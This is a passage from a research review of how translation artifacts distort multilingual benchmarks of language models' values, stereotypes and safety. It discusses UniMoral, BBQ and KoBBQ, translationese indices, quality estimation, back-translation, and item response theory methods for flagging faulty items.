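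Researchers also have to use the question wording from the same survey round as the human answers they compare with the model's. Mohler and colleagues cite a newspaper report that changes to World Values Survey translations in later rounds made it impossible to follow trends in some countries. A model given the newest version of a question may be answering a different question from the one people answered ten years earlier.

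Faulty wording could also affect the main result of Kazemi and colleagues. They found that GPT-4o misjudged a country's answers more than five times as often in the languages with the least online text as in those with the most. Scarce training data is the obvious explanation for the gap, but odd phrasing like that in the Shona version may also contribute if people cope with it better than a model does.

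Wightman and colleagues instead asked models the European Social Survey's questions only in English and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. This keeps the questions the same for every model. However, most of the people had answered translations, so a model could appear to disagree with one country partly because of the wording used there. The survey's translations are more careful than most, which limits the risk. Researchers could check for this effect by giving the models the wording used in each country and seeing where their agreement with respondents changes.

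## Moral dilemmas and stereotype tests in translation

The answer to a moral dilemma can depend on who the people in it are, how they are related and how they speak to each other. A translator has to preserve these details, and in many languages must also specify some that English leaves open.

### What changes in a translated scenario

UniMoral is a set of moral dilemmas in six languages. In an example from *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025), a police officer must decide whether to arrest his cousin on weak evidence. Chinese has no general word for "cousin". The Chinese story uses *tangxiong*, an older male cousin on the father's side, but the first answer option uses *biaoxiongdi*, which means cousins through the mother or a paternal aunt. "Guilt" became *zui'e*, which is closer to "evil".

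The translation damages the second option most. In English, the officer delays the arrest and investigates further, which risks more victims but allows for the possibility that the cousin is innocent. The Chinese version omits both the action and the benefit, leaving only the risks, so few readers would choose it, whatever their values.

Both options have the same form in English. In the Russian version, the first is a polite command to the reader ("Arrest your cousin") and the second is an impersonal infinitive ("To stop the arrest"), which changes the tone.

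Translators into German must choose between the informal "du" and the formal "Sie" for the English "you", which can also change the relationship between the people in a dilemma. "Kannst du für mich lügen?" ("Can you lie for me?") sounds like a request from a friend, while "Können Sie für mich lügen?" sounds like one from an acquaintance or a client. A model that gives weight to loyalty might answer the two differently. Grammatical gender can add information too. "A nurse took medicine home for a neighbour" doesn't specify the nurse's sex, but a Spanish translator normally has to write "una enfermera" or "un enfermero".

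If judgments often depend on a single word, translation might distort longer scenarios less, but the evidence is mixed. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek to translate English moral tests into four languages, and bilingual annotators checked the results. On one-sentence items, GPT-4 was 96.5% accurate in English and 88.1% in Chinese. On long items that spelled out the relevant moral principles, the gap nearly vanished (91.1% and 90.6%). But GPT-3.5's gap grew from 8 points on the short items to 25 on the long ones.

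### The Moral Machine's own translations

A benchmark can avoid new translation errors by reusing the wording that participants in an earlier study answered. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone, and collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages.

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave language models 6,500 scenarios from the Moral Machine website, using the site's own translations. Native speakers translated the only new text, an instruction to answer "1" or "2". The models' preferences varied between languages and differed from people's. Llama 3, for instance, tended to save fewer lives rather than more.

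Reusing the human experiment's translations makes the comparison between models and people fairer, because any odd wording was present for both. It doesn't make Arabic results comparable with English ones, because a faulty translation could still cause differences between languages, as it can between countries in a survey. The comparison with people is also imperfect because they saw pictures, while the models got only text.

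Missing answers were another problem. Across all models, 38% of Arabic sessions contained a blocked prompt or an unusable answer, compared with 1% in English. Gemini's filters blocked many Arabic prompts. Vida and colleagues dropped the models that failed most often and repeated failed sessions, so the surviving Arabic answers may come from an unrepresentative set of scenarios.

### Separating the story's language from the reasoning's

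When a model judges a translated dilemma, it usually also reasons in the new language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately. It used 847 English posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark, rewritten in the style of the Reddit posts. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit posts into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese dilemmas into English. Nine models judged both sets in all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language.

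Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of authors a model judges to have acted wrongly when the story is in language s and the model has to reason in language r. Then:

reasoning effect = ½ × {|Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)|}

story effect = ½ × {|Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)|}

Baidu's Ernie condemned fewer of the Reddit authors when it reasoned in Chinese than when it reasoned in English. The rate fell from 54.9% to 33.7% with English stories and from 57.4% to 30.9% with Chinese stories. Changing the reasoning language shifted the rate by about 24 points on average, while changing the story language shifted it by less than 3.

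Li and colleagues report that the reasoning effect was about twice the story effect on average. The rates they publish for each model give different averages from the ones in their text, but the reasoning effect is larger either way:

| Stories | Source of the average | Reasoning effect | Story effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Stated in the paper | 7.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Reddit | Calculated from each model's rates | 11.3 points | 7.2 points |
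| Chinese | Stated in the paper | 6.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Chinese | Calculated from each model's rates | 6.2 points | 2.0 points |

In one Reddit post, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her, to stop showering together. A model condemned her for imposing a needless rule on stressed guests when everything was in English, but when everything was in Chinese it sided with her, citing a homeowner's right to set rules and the awkwardness of shared bathing in Chinese families.

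The reasoning effect may not come only from the language of the reasoning. The instruction told the model that it was a native Chinese (or English) speaker who thinks only in that language, which encourages role-playing. Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English about the Chinese benchmark's original stories, yet the instruction still raised its rate of condemnation by 12 points, so something other than the language of its reasoning must have changed its verdicts. Among the six models that followed the instructions at least 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the story effect was 3.5. Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as English reasoning, measured in characters.

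### Could translation explain the differences?

Li and colleagues argue that translation artifacts are unlikely to be the cause. Five language models rated how prominent six moral themes, such as loyalty and purity, were in each story. The average rating hardly differed between a story and its translation (a standardised difference, Cohen's d, below 0.025). The researchers contrast this with "observed effects" above 1.6. They add that the Chinese dilemmas were translated more faithfully than the Reddit ones (average similarity of 0.79 versus 0.71) but showed larger effects.

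The first comparison uses the wrong number. The figures above 1.6 measure how much more lenient the models were than people, not how much their verdicts changed with language. The Reddit figure of 1.64 matches the models' English verdicts on the original English stories, which involve no translation. The standardised difference between all-English and all-Chinese verdicts was 0.64.

Even 0.64 can't be compared directly with 0.025, because 0.64 is the average change in verdicts divided by how much that change varies between models, while 0.025 is the average change in a rating divided by how much ratings vary between stories.

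The average rating can also stay the same while many stories change. If translation makes 10 stories in 100 sound more disloyal and 10 sound equally less so, the average doesn't move, but a model might reverse its verdict on any of those 20. Changing only the language of the Reddit stories reversed between 12% and 28% of each model's verdicts, often in opposite directions. Uneven translation could cause this, but so could ordinary sensitivity to rewording. The experiment has no English paraphrases to show how many verdicts rewording alone would reverse.

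The second argument doesn't fit the results either. Based on the 13 models' published rates, moving from all-English to all-Chinese lowered the rate of condemnation by an average of 5.8 points on the Reddit stories but only 3.7 on the Chinese ones. The story effect was also smaller on the Chinese set by either calculation, and only the gap between models and people was larger there. If anything, language effects were smaller where the translations were better, but two such different sets of stories can't establish a pattern.

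Neither quality check is sensitive to the details that matter here. The similarity score comes from a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its overall meaning. "Frenemy" and the Chinese slang term "plastic sister" scored only 0.43, although Li and colleagues consider them equivalent. Another pair scored 0.54. The quoted English describes a sister-in-law who "lives at home" while her mother pays her bills, but in the Chinese she is about sixty and is "lying flat", slang for giving up on ambition. That makes her sound much more blameworthy, yet the researchers present the translation as acceptable and its score as misleadingly low.

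The translations of other posts replaced YouTube with the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and text messages with WeChat. The translation prompt had asked for cultural adaptation where appropriate, so some of the Chinese stories are localized. The story effect therefore combines the effects of language and setting, as in the comparisons of localized harmful prompts.

Two of the five models that rated the stories' themes had also translated the stories. Two bilingual members of the team rated 40 deliberately difficult cases. Their agreement with the models, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.00 to 0.41 depending on the theme, where 1 is perfect. The models were usually within a point of the human ratings, but that is easy to achieve on a five-point scale where most ratings are similar.

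A second translation is a better test. When the researchers retranslated the Reddit posts with Google Translate, condemnation fell by 2.6 points from all-English to all-Chinese, instead of 5.6. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.188), but the data are compatible with the choice of translator accounting for half of the drop. The reasoning effect was still about twice the story effect, averaging 7.8 and 3.4 points across eight models, or 4.9 and 2.9 without Ernie.

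The strongest evidence against a translation artifact comes from the untranslated stories. Changing only the reasoning language moved the rate of condemnation by an average of 11.3 points for the original English posts and 5.6 points for the original Chinese dilemmas, according to the published rates. Translation therefore can't explain the effect of reasoning language, though it could still explain much of the effect of story language. Two native Chinese speakers approved a random sample of translations, but a sample of stories whose verdicts flipped with the story's language would have been more informative.

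### Is UniMoral a translation-free control?

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tried to rule out translation effects by including a dataset they regarded as native. They tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three of their four datasets were translated with Meta's SeamlessM4T-v2, two from English and one from Chinese. The fourth was UniMoral, whose scenarios and human judgments they describe as collected independently in each language.

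By this report's definitions, UniMoral is a translated benchmark with native labels. The labels are human judgments, but Kumar and Jurgens generated the scenarios in English with a language model, partly from psychology experiments and partly from Reddit posts, and then translated them with the same SeamlessM4T-v2 system. They say they checked the translations by hand, but the faulty Chinese example about the police officer comes from their paper.

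The scores are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures agreement with the human answers. On the English-origin sets, models did best in English. On the Chinese-origin set, they averaged 0.51 to 0.52 in English and Russian and 0.46 in Chinese. Many of these scores are close to random guessing. On UniMoral, the averages were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

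English therefore leads on both the translated sets and UniMoral. Translation could still be a cause, because UniMoral's other five versions are also translated from English. UniMoral's labels do remove one advantage of English, because each language has its own human answers, from annotators who read the same translated text as the models. For example, Chinese annotators also judged the Chinese option that had lost its action.

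The Hindi result is probably weak evidence about moral reasoning. If the two answers are equally common, a model that always picks the same one gets a weighted F1 of 0.33. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less in Hindi, so many of them may have been repeating one answer or failing to give a readable one. The Hindi text must have been at least partly usable, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.79 in Hindi and 0.77 in English.

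The labels are also noisy, because each scenario had three annotators per language and the dilemmas are meant to divide people. If 60% of Hindi speakers favour one action, a majority of three randomly chosen speakers will favour it only about 65% of the time.

A second finding holds only on the translated sets, where scenarios with more words related to care were more likely to get a "permissible" verdict in four of the six languages. On UniMoral, how much the annotators valued care didn't significantly predict the models' choices in any language. The two analyses measure different things, though, and UniMoral has only 194 items per language. The analysis of the translated sets also relies on a machine-translated dictionary of moral words. When its entries were translated back into English, their average similarity to the originals was 0.68 for Arabic and 0.81 for Hindi, so some words had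 probably lost or changed their moral meaning.

Farid and colleagues also checked their translations by plotting numerical representations of sentences, and found that versions of the same scenario clustered together. But they plotted only ten scenarios per group, and the program they used was built to place translations near each other, so a translation that named the wrong kind of cousin would still land in the right cluster.

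### Stereotype tests and the Korean BBQ

Translating a stereotype test raises an additional problem, which is that the stereotype may not exist in the other country. The best-known English test is *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022). One of its items describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. Since the text doesn't say, the correct answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. A second version of the item adds the missing information, to test whether the model accepts an answer that contradicts the stereotype.

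For the ambiguous items, a simple bias score is:

bias = (stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / all answers

Suppose a Korean translation has 100 ambiguous items, but only 60 concern stereotypes that Koreans hold. On those 60, a model gives 24 stereotyped answers and 6 opposite ones, a bias of 30%. On the other 40, it gives 6 of each. Its bias on the whole test is 18%, which understates its bias on the stereotypes that Koreans hold. If the model has learned American stereotypes from English text, it might also score 30% on the other 40 items, which would be real bias but would not reflect Korean stereotypes.

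Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) adapted the test in *KoBBQ* by sorting the original items into three classes:

- They kept items whose stereotype also exists in Korea, after adapting the wording and cultural details.
- They changed the target group where Koreans apply a similar stereotype to different people.
- They dropped items that didn't fit Korean society.

The Korean benchmark also includes newly written items, some of them in four new categories: region of origin within Korea, family structure, political orientation and educational background. In a large survey, Koreans indicated which stereotypes they recognised and which groups they applied them to. The benchmark has 268 templates, 80 of them in the new categories. Filling the templates with different groups and names produces 76,048 questions.

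A plain translation would contain none of the 80 templates and would keep the items that the Korean team dropped. The models' measured biases clearly differed between *KoBBQ* and a machine translation of *BBQ*, but the two tests differ in both wording and content, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from translation errors. Race, ethnicity and nationality account for 51,856 of the *KoBBQ* questions, or 68%, so an average over all questions would mostly reflect that category.

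Grammar alone can invalidate a translated stereotype test. For *GG-BBQ*, a 2025 German adaptation, Satheesh, Klug and colleagues machine-translated *BBQ*'s gender identity items and corrected them with a language expert's help. They concluded that manual revision was essential because German has grammatical gender. For instance, if an item mentions a man and a woman and asks "Who was the secretary?", the translation "Wer war die Sekretärin?" reveals that the secretary was the woman. A model that picks her has read the grammar correctly, but the test would count the answer as bias. A gendered noun in the question would cause this problem in both of *GG-BBQ*'s item sets, one of which uses terms such as "woman" and the other first names.

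## Detecting translation artifacts in the text of a benchmark

A German reader would notice that the feminine "die Sekretärin" gives away the answer to a stereotype question. But few benchmark makers can pay native speakers to read thousands of items in a dozen languages, so they use programs that examine only the text, before testing any model. Some programs measure how much a text sounds like a translation. Others estimate whether the translation preserves the source's meaning.

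### The Translationese-index

The early classifiers needed long passages and gave only a yes or no. Liu and colleagues wanted to measure how translated a single text sounds. They used their pairs of literal and idiomatic Chinese translations to train two copies of a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to translate English into Chinese. One copy learned only from the literal versions and the other only from the idiomatic ones. The index compares how probable each copy finds a translation *y* of a source text *x*:

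T-index = log P_literal(*y* | *x*) − log P_idiomatic(*y* | *x*)

The index is the log-probability that the copy trained on literal translations gives a text, minus the log-probability from the copy trained on idiomatic ones. If these are −40 and −46, the index is 6, and a higher index means more translationese. An unusual topic or genre makes a text less probable for both copies, so the subtraction removes most of its effect. One copy would not be enough, because even the copy trained on idiomatic translations generally gave the literal versions a higher probability.

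After training on 1,000 pairs from *Oliver Twist*, the index distinguished literal from idiomatic translations of other passages from the novel with 95.8% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% for other genres and for translations by a second model, but fell to 79.0% for German and 82.3% for French. These figures somewhat overstate how well the index would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each test set and the two versions were meant to be extremely literal and extremely idiomatic.

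The index performed less well on ordinary translations. More than ten translation students rated each of 150 machine translations from 0 to 5 for translationese, and the best version of the index correlated with their average ratings at 0.418. Five other people read 150 pairs of translations and chose the one in each pair that sounded more translated. The same version of the index agreed with the majority on 84.6% of the pairs where all five people agreed, but on only 57.8% where they split three to two. Its agreement over all 150 pairs works out to 72%.

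The index is therefore more useful for comparing two translations of a whole benchmark than for rejecting a single prompt. It also requires an English source, which an item originally written in Chinese doesn't have.

### Neural classifiers and short items

A neural classifier learns its own cues from labelled text and works without the source text. Yemanberhan and colleagues trained two such classifiers to tell human from machine translation, using 110,000 sentences from EU legislation. People had translated half of the sentences and four open models the rest. On single English sentences, the classifiers were most accurate on new legislation and hardly better than guessing on medical text.

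For Swahili and Afrikaans, the researchers had only 3,000 training examples per language. Balanced accuracy was 64% to 67% on single sentences from the same collection as the training data. On conversational sentences it was 55% to 59% in Swahili and 67% to 75% in Afrikaans. Accuracy was much higher on passages of several sentences in Afrikaans (up to 97%), but improved less reliably in Swahili. All the low-resource test translations came from systems whose translations were also in the training data, so accuracy on a new translator's work would probably be lower.

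Classifiers that separate translated from native text also perform poorly on short items. *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) reports F1 scores of about 60% on short segments, where guessing would give 50%, and 74% to 84% on whole documents. A benchmark maker could join many prompts into one long text, but unrelated prompts lack the links between sentences that a document has. Nobody seems to have tested whether joining prompts works.

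Chatbots are worse at detecting machine translation. Given no examples, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified only 16% to 23% of the machine-translated sentences from English legislation, because they labelled most fluent text as human. When Yemanberhan and colleagues gave them six examples, the chatbots identified about 45% of the lowest-quality translations across all the datasets and about 16% of the highest-quality ones. They would therefore label most of a well-translated benchmark as human work.

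### Translationese in text that models write

Some benchmark makers have a language model write items directly in the target language instead of translating them. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether text written this way is free of translationese in German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto and English. For each language, they trained a classifier on native passages and human translations, using features such as function words and sequences of parts of speech. Most of the passages were about 2,000 words long and came from the European Parliament. The English classifier labelled 90% of machine-translated passages as translated, although its training data included no machine translation, so it must have learned something about translation in general, not just the habits of particular translators.

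The researchers then had two models write directly in each language, composing the openings of Wikipedia articles in Pashto and continuing parliamentary speeches in the other languages. The classifiers labelled 60.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's German passages and 56.6% of its Spanish ones as translated, compared with 37.6% and 34.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Rates were lower in Greek and Pashto, possibly because the models had been trained on less translated text in those languages. The models avoided rare words typical of translations, such as the German "äußerst" ("extremely"). The classifiers detected their text by the frequency of common words such as "auch" ("also"), which native German speakers use more often than translators do.

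The English classifier also labelled some of the models' English as translated. But when Valentini and colleagues trained it on a cleaner version of the corpus, limited to speeches by confirmed native speakers, it detected little or no translationese in the models' English. They warn that the first result may have come from noise in the dataset. With the cleaner data, the models' German still scored 18 to 26 points higher than their English, so noise alone doesn't explain the results.

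The cleaner classifier also missed more real translations. The original German classifier had recognised every passage that Gemini or Llama translated, but the new one recognised 76.0% of Gemini's and 60.6% of Llama's, perhaps partly because it had less than half as much training data. Another problem is that the German prompts may have encouraged translationese. The models had to continue the opening sentence of an English speech in the same style, and the German version of that sentence was itself a translation.

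In a small check, a native speaker read single German sentences from the test set and judged that none of Gemini's were translated. An item that a model wrote in German could therefore satisfy a German reader and still have some statistical traits of a translation, so benchmark makers shouldn't call it native-authored just because it has no English original. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the adapted and the translated prompts in the Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer comparison, so the wording of the adapted prompts may have been no more native, even though their content was local. A positive result from a detector also doesn't prove that anyone translated the items.

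### Quality estimation

Quality estimation programs such as CometKiwi use the source text and its translation to predict how highly a human would rate the translation. In *IndicDBBench*, Dawar, Karanth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on a benchmark of database questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash had translated from English into Indian languages. CometKiwi scored 5,160 translations in five languages, and the researchers flagged the 408 that scored below 0.737. Native speakers then compared all the flagged translations and a random sample of the others with the English.

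The reviewers found a different meaning in 37.7% of the flagged items and 5.2% of the unflagged ones, so the flags were useful. But most of the errors were in unflagged items, because there were far more of those. At the rates for Hindi, CometKiwi would flag 28 of every 1,000 questions, about 11 of them mistranslated, and pass the other 972, about 39 of them mistranslated. In four of the five languages, it missed 76% to 89% of the estimated errors. Typical errors in the benchmark were "maize" translated as "sorghum" and "descending order" as "ascending order".

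Marathi was the exception, with 26% of its translations flagged. Dawar and colleagues attribute this to the way CometKiwi scores Marathi, not to worse translations. But their reviewers rejected 37.3% of the flagged Marathi items, about the same share as in the other languages. If CometKiwi had simply underrated the Marathi translations, the reviewers should have rejected a smaller share, so the translations probably were worse.

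Average CometKiwi scores are a poor basis for comparing languages. In the collection that Al Sahili and colleagues translated, Bengali had the highest average score of the 11 languages (0.86), but also the second-highest share of harmful prompts that a language model judged harmless after translation (8.5%). The judge made mistakes too, but the quality scores did not indicate any problem. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank items within a language.

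*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) relies more heavily on such scores. Its translations into six languages had average CometKiwi scores within about 0.06 of each other. The paper calls this gap far smaller than the differences between languages in how much a model loses from safety training, and concludes that translation quality is an implausible explanation for those differences. But the two gaps are in different units, and a difference of 0.06 doesn't show how many prompts changed meaning. The paper's checks by native speakers, and its second round of judging on English translations of the models' answers, are better evidence.

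A language model can instead check directly whether a translation kept the harmful intent, if it knows the language well enough. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a trial in which such a checker rejected 29 of 30 harmful Amharic translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched off the check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which are the kind of languages where translation errors are most likely.

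### Back-translation similarity

Another common check uses a program to compare each item's back-translation with the English original, measuring either their overlap in letters and words or closeness in meaning.

*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) measured how close the translated prompts in a stereotype benchmark were in meaning to the originals, using 50 prompts for each combination of language and topic. The median similarity was above 0.90 for every combination, which the paper takes as confirmation that the translations preserved the meaning. But a median does not show how bad the worst translations are, and dropping a "not" may hardly change the similarity. Nigerian Pidgin scored highest, at 0.995, which the paper attributes to its closeness to English, but a translation that left most of the English unchanged would score just as well.

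Dawar and colleagues found a similar problem. In four of five languages, their machine translations, when translated back, matched their originals more closely by one measure than professional translations of other texts did. They attribute this to their questions' repetitive wording, which is easy to translate back, and don't claim that their translations were better.

They also found that quality estimation and back-translation miss different faults. Quality estimation was fairly good at finding questions left in English and translations with leftover English instructions, but back-translation did no better than chance because English text stays the same when translated back into English. When Gemini had answered in the wrong Indian language, CometKiwi gave normal scores, while the back-translation was garbled and scored very low. Using both methods is therefore better than using either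 alone.

Evidence is mixed on whether back-translation reveals serious errors. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was back-translated into perfect English. It also cites a study with physicians in which back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than quality estimation did. For *AskQE* (2025), researchers inserted errors into translations, and GPT-4 judged that 87% to 90% of the errors were still identifiable after back-translation. However, GPT-4 was given the correct translation for comparison, which a benchmark maker usually wouldn't have.

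For safety prompts, a more relevant comparison is whether the back-translated text gets the same safety label as the original. *CultureGuard* (2025) uses this check to filter training data. However, a mistake in the back-translation can cause the filter to remove a good item. This loss is tolerable in training data, but in a benchmark it could leave each language with a different set of prompts.

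### The EU20 audit

Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, combined several automatic checks on EU20, the DeepL translations of five English tests.

The researchers began with a structural audit for missing text, missing items and misplaced answer keys. The answer keys were all correct. In HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, 327 of the 10,042 English items had an empty answer option in at least one language. DeepL apparently had trouble translating options that were only sentence fragments. The worked examples that a model sees before each question in the translated HellaSwag also came from the test questions. The researchers calculate that this could raise a score by at most about 0.08 points. They retranslated only the defective fields.

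The second step used xCOMET-XXL, which scores translations from 0 to 1. Median scores by language were 0.97 to 0.98 for ARC, a science test with short questions, and 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag, with the other three tests in between. Longer items tended to score lower, but not necessarily because their translations were worse. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined up to five error-free segments into longer passages, and scores from all six quality estimation systems they tested fell by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100. They didn't include xCOMET-XXL in this experiment, but an effect of that size would explain only part of HellaSwag's lower scores.

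In the third step, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large marked the errors in each item and classified them by type and severity. An error type counted if at least two of the three models found it. No errors were found in 72.6% of ARC items, 66.3% of the exam questions in MMLU and 19.3% of HellaSwag items. Between 74% and 88% of the accuracy errors were major, while at least 92% of the fluency errors were minor.

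All three steps identified HellaSwag as the test most in need of repair, which helps a team decide where to send its human reviewers. The paper also concludes that the translations lose quality mainly through mistranslation, not style. This conclusion is less certain, because the instructions defined a major error as one that impairs the meaning, so a stiff but clear sentence could only count as a minor error. In the same team's comparison with professional translators, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Mistral-Large also found few of the passages the translators had marked.

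### High scores for literal translations

The second step of the audit also compared three translations of MMLU. In all five languages tested, xCOMET-XXL scored DeepL's unedited version higher than Global-MMLU, which people had edited. In Romanian, for example, the median score was 0.93 for DeepL and 0.88 for Global-MMLU. DeepL may have been more accurate, but Thellmann and colleagues suggest that xCOMET-XXL was biased towards its phrasing.

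Other studies have found a preference for literal or machine-like wording. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, gave 21 systems English sentences containing idioms, each with a literal and an idiomatic translation, in nine languages. One sentence said that someone would repay a debt "when pigs fly". The equivalent French idiom is "quand les poules auront des dents" ("when hens have teeth"), while the literal translation keeps the flying pigs. Most systems scored the literal translations higher. Only the two larger versions of Google's MetricX-24 and the language model Gemma-4-31B consistently scored the idiomatic ones higher; CometKiwi and xCOMET-XXL did not.

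In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers generally preferred human translations of fiction, but CometKiwi gave the machine translations a higher average score (0.760 against 0.722). *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that automatic metrics tend to reward literal translation and miss differences in register, such as formal wording for a casual request.

These preferences follow from what the programs measure. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) classes quality estimation as a measure of accuracy, because it compares a translation with its source, and argues that naturalness needs a separate measure. A word-for-word translation is easy to match to its source, even if no native speaker would write it. Style still has some effect on the scores, though. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that COMET scores differ between translations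 with and without translationese.

Using quality estimation to choose between translations can make a benchmark more literal. M-ALERT chose the highest-scoring of three machine translations for each prompt. This probably removed some mistranslations, but it may also have favoured the candidates closest to the English wording.

The German question "Wer war die Sekretärin?" is accurate and idiomatic, and it translates back into English as "Who was the secretary?" Its only fault is that the feminine noun reveals the answer. Even a program that recognised natural German perfectly would probably accept it, but a reader notices the fault by treating the sentence as a test question. The table therefore includes native readers alongside the automatic methods.

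| Method | Artifacts it can detect | Languages | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks and language identification | Empty, missing or untranslated text | Nearly any | Very low |
| Classifier using word and grammar counts | Translationese in long passages or whole sets | Those with enough native and translated text; tested in five | Low once trained |
| Neural classifier | Machine translation, mainly in longer passages | Tested in English, Spanish, Swahili and Afrikaans | Thousands of labelled sentences, then low |
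| Translationese-index | Literal phrasing, when comparing translations | Mainly Chinese; weaker in German and French | 1,000 to 5,000 translation pairs and two small models |
| Quality estimation | Some mistranslations and untranslated text | Many, but scores aren't comparable between languages | Low |
| Automatic error marking | Location and type of some mistranslations | Tested in 20 European languages | Several language model calls per item |
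| Back-translation similarity | Large changes of meaning, wrong language | Any with a second translation system | One extra translation per item |
| Comparison of safety labels | Harmful intent lost or added | Those the judge or back-translator handles well | One or two model calls per version |
| Native readers | All of these, plus revealed answers and foreign settings, but not subtle word frequencies | Any with bilingual readers | High; at least two readers per language |

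## Detecting translation artifacts from models' answers

Models' answers can reveal a faulty question that looks fine when read. If the models that do best on the rest of a test get a question wrong while the weakest models get it right, the question or its answer key is probably faulty.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to nine benchmarks in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that each benchmark measures a single ability, so models that do well overall should also tend to do well on each item. Their program flagged items that broke this pattern, and experts then read them. In the best case, 84% of the flagged items had a clear flaw.

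That method could find a Swahili item with two identical options, using only answers to the Swahili test. It would miss an item that translation had merely made harder, because strong models would still do better on it than weak ones. Finding those items requires comparing each item's difficulty between languages, after adjusting for models being weaker overall in some languages.

### Item response theory

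A percentage score depends on both the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the items. *Item response theory* (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates the two separately. Its simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 27% when ability is one unit below.

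Researchers estimate θ and b from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. They mark every answer right or wrong, then have a program search for the values that best fit the table. An item that only the strongest models solve gets a high b.

The two-parameter version adds *discrimination*, a, which is how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

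If a = 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. If a = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. A garbled question may have low discrimination (a low value of a), because ability helps less when the wording makes no sense. The three-parameter version adds a guessing parameter, c, which is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right. For a question with four equally plausible options, c would be about 0.25.

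In a safety test, a safe answer counts as correct. Ability is a model's general tendency to answer harmful prompts safely, and a difficult prompt is one that often gets a harmful answer.

### Differential item functioning

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of getting it right in two languages. A lower success rate on the Swahili version isn't enough to show DIF, since the models may be worse at Swahili in general.

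Suppose an English item has a difficulty of 0, so a model with ability θ = 1 has a 73% chance of solving it. Most items are effectively 0.5 units harder in Swahili, which would lower the model's chance on this item to 62%. But this item is effectively 1.5 units harder, which lowers the chance to 38%. The extra unit of difficulty is differential item functioning (DIF), and it suggests that something is wrong with this item's translation.

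A simpler method, Mantel-Haenszel, doesn't require item response theory (IRT). It groups test-takers by total score, then compares the odds of success on the item between languages within each group.

Budgell, Raju and Quartetti (1995), in *Analysis of Differential Item Functioning in Translated Assessment Instruments*, used this method and three based on IRT to check an ability test used by the Canadian government. Professional translators and a committee of bilingual psychologists had translated it into French. The researchers drew two groups of 1,000 English speakers and two of 1,000 French speakers. The methods flagged 4 to 7 of the 15 numerical items in comparisons between languages, but none in comparisons between the two English groups or between the two French groups. The flags were therefore not just chance, though differences in schooling could have caused some of them.

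Differential item functioning (DIF) statistics don't show what is wrong with an item, so someone has to read it. *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018) describes a panel that revised 37 flagged items from a verbal test given in Hebrew and Russian. Translators had attributed the DIF to word difficulty, format, content or cultural relevance. After revision, DIF fell for 27 items (12 significantly) and rose for eight (two significantly). Some of the improvement might have happened without the revisions, because items picked for extreme results tend to look less extreme when retested.

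### Anchor items

If models do worse on every Swahili item, they may be, say, 0.5 units less able in Swahili, or every item may be 0.5 units harder. Both explanations predict the same answers, because the Rasch model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) cites a proof that item difficulties can be estimated from the data only relative to each other.

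To separate translation artifacts from differences in ability, researchers choose *anchor items* that they assume are equally difficult in both languages. They attribute any difference on the anchors to ability and judge the other items against them.

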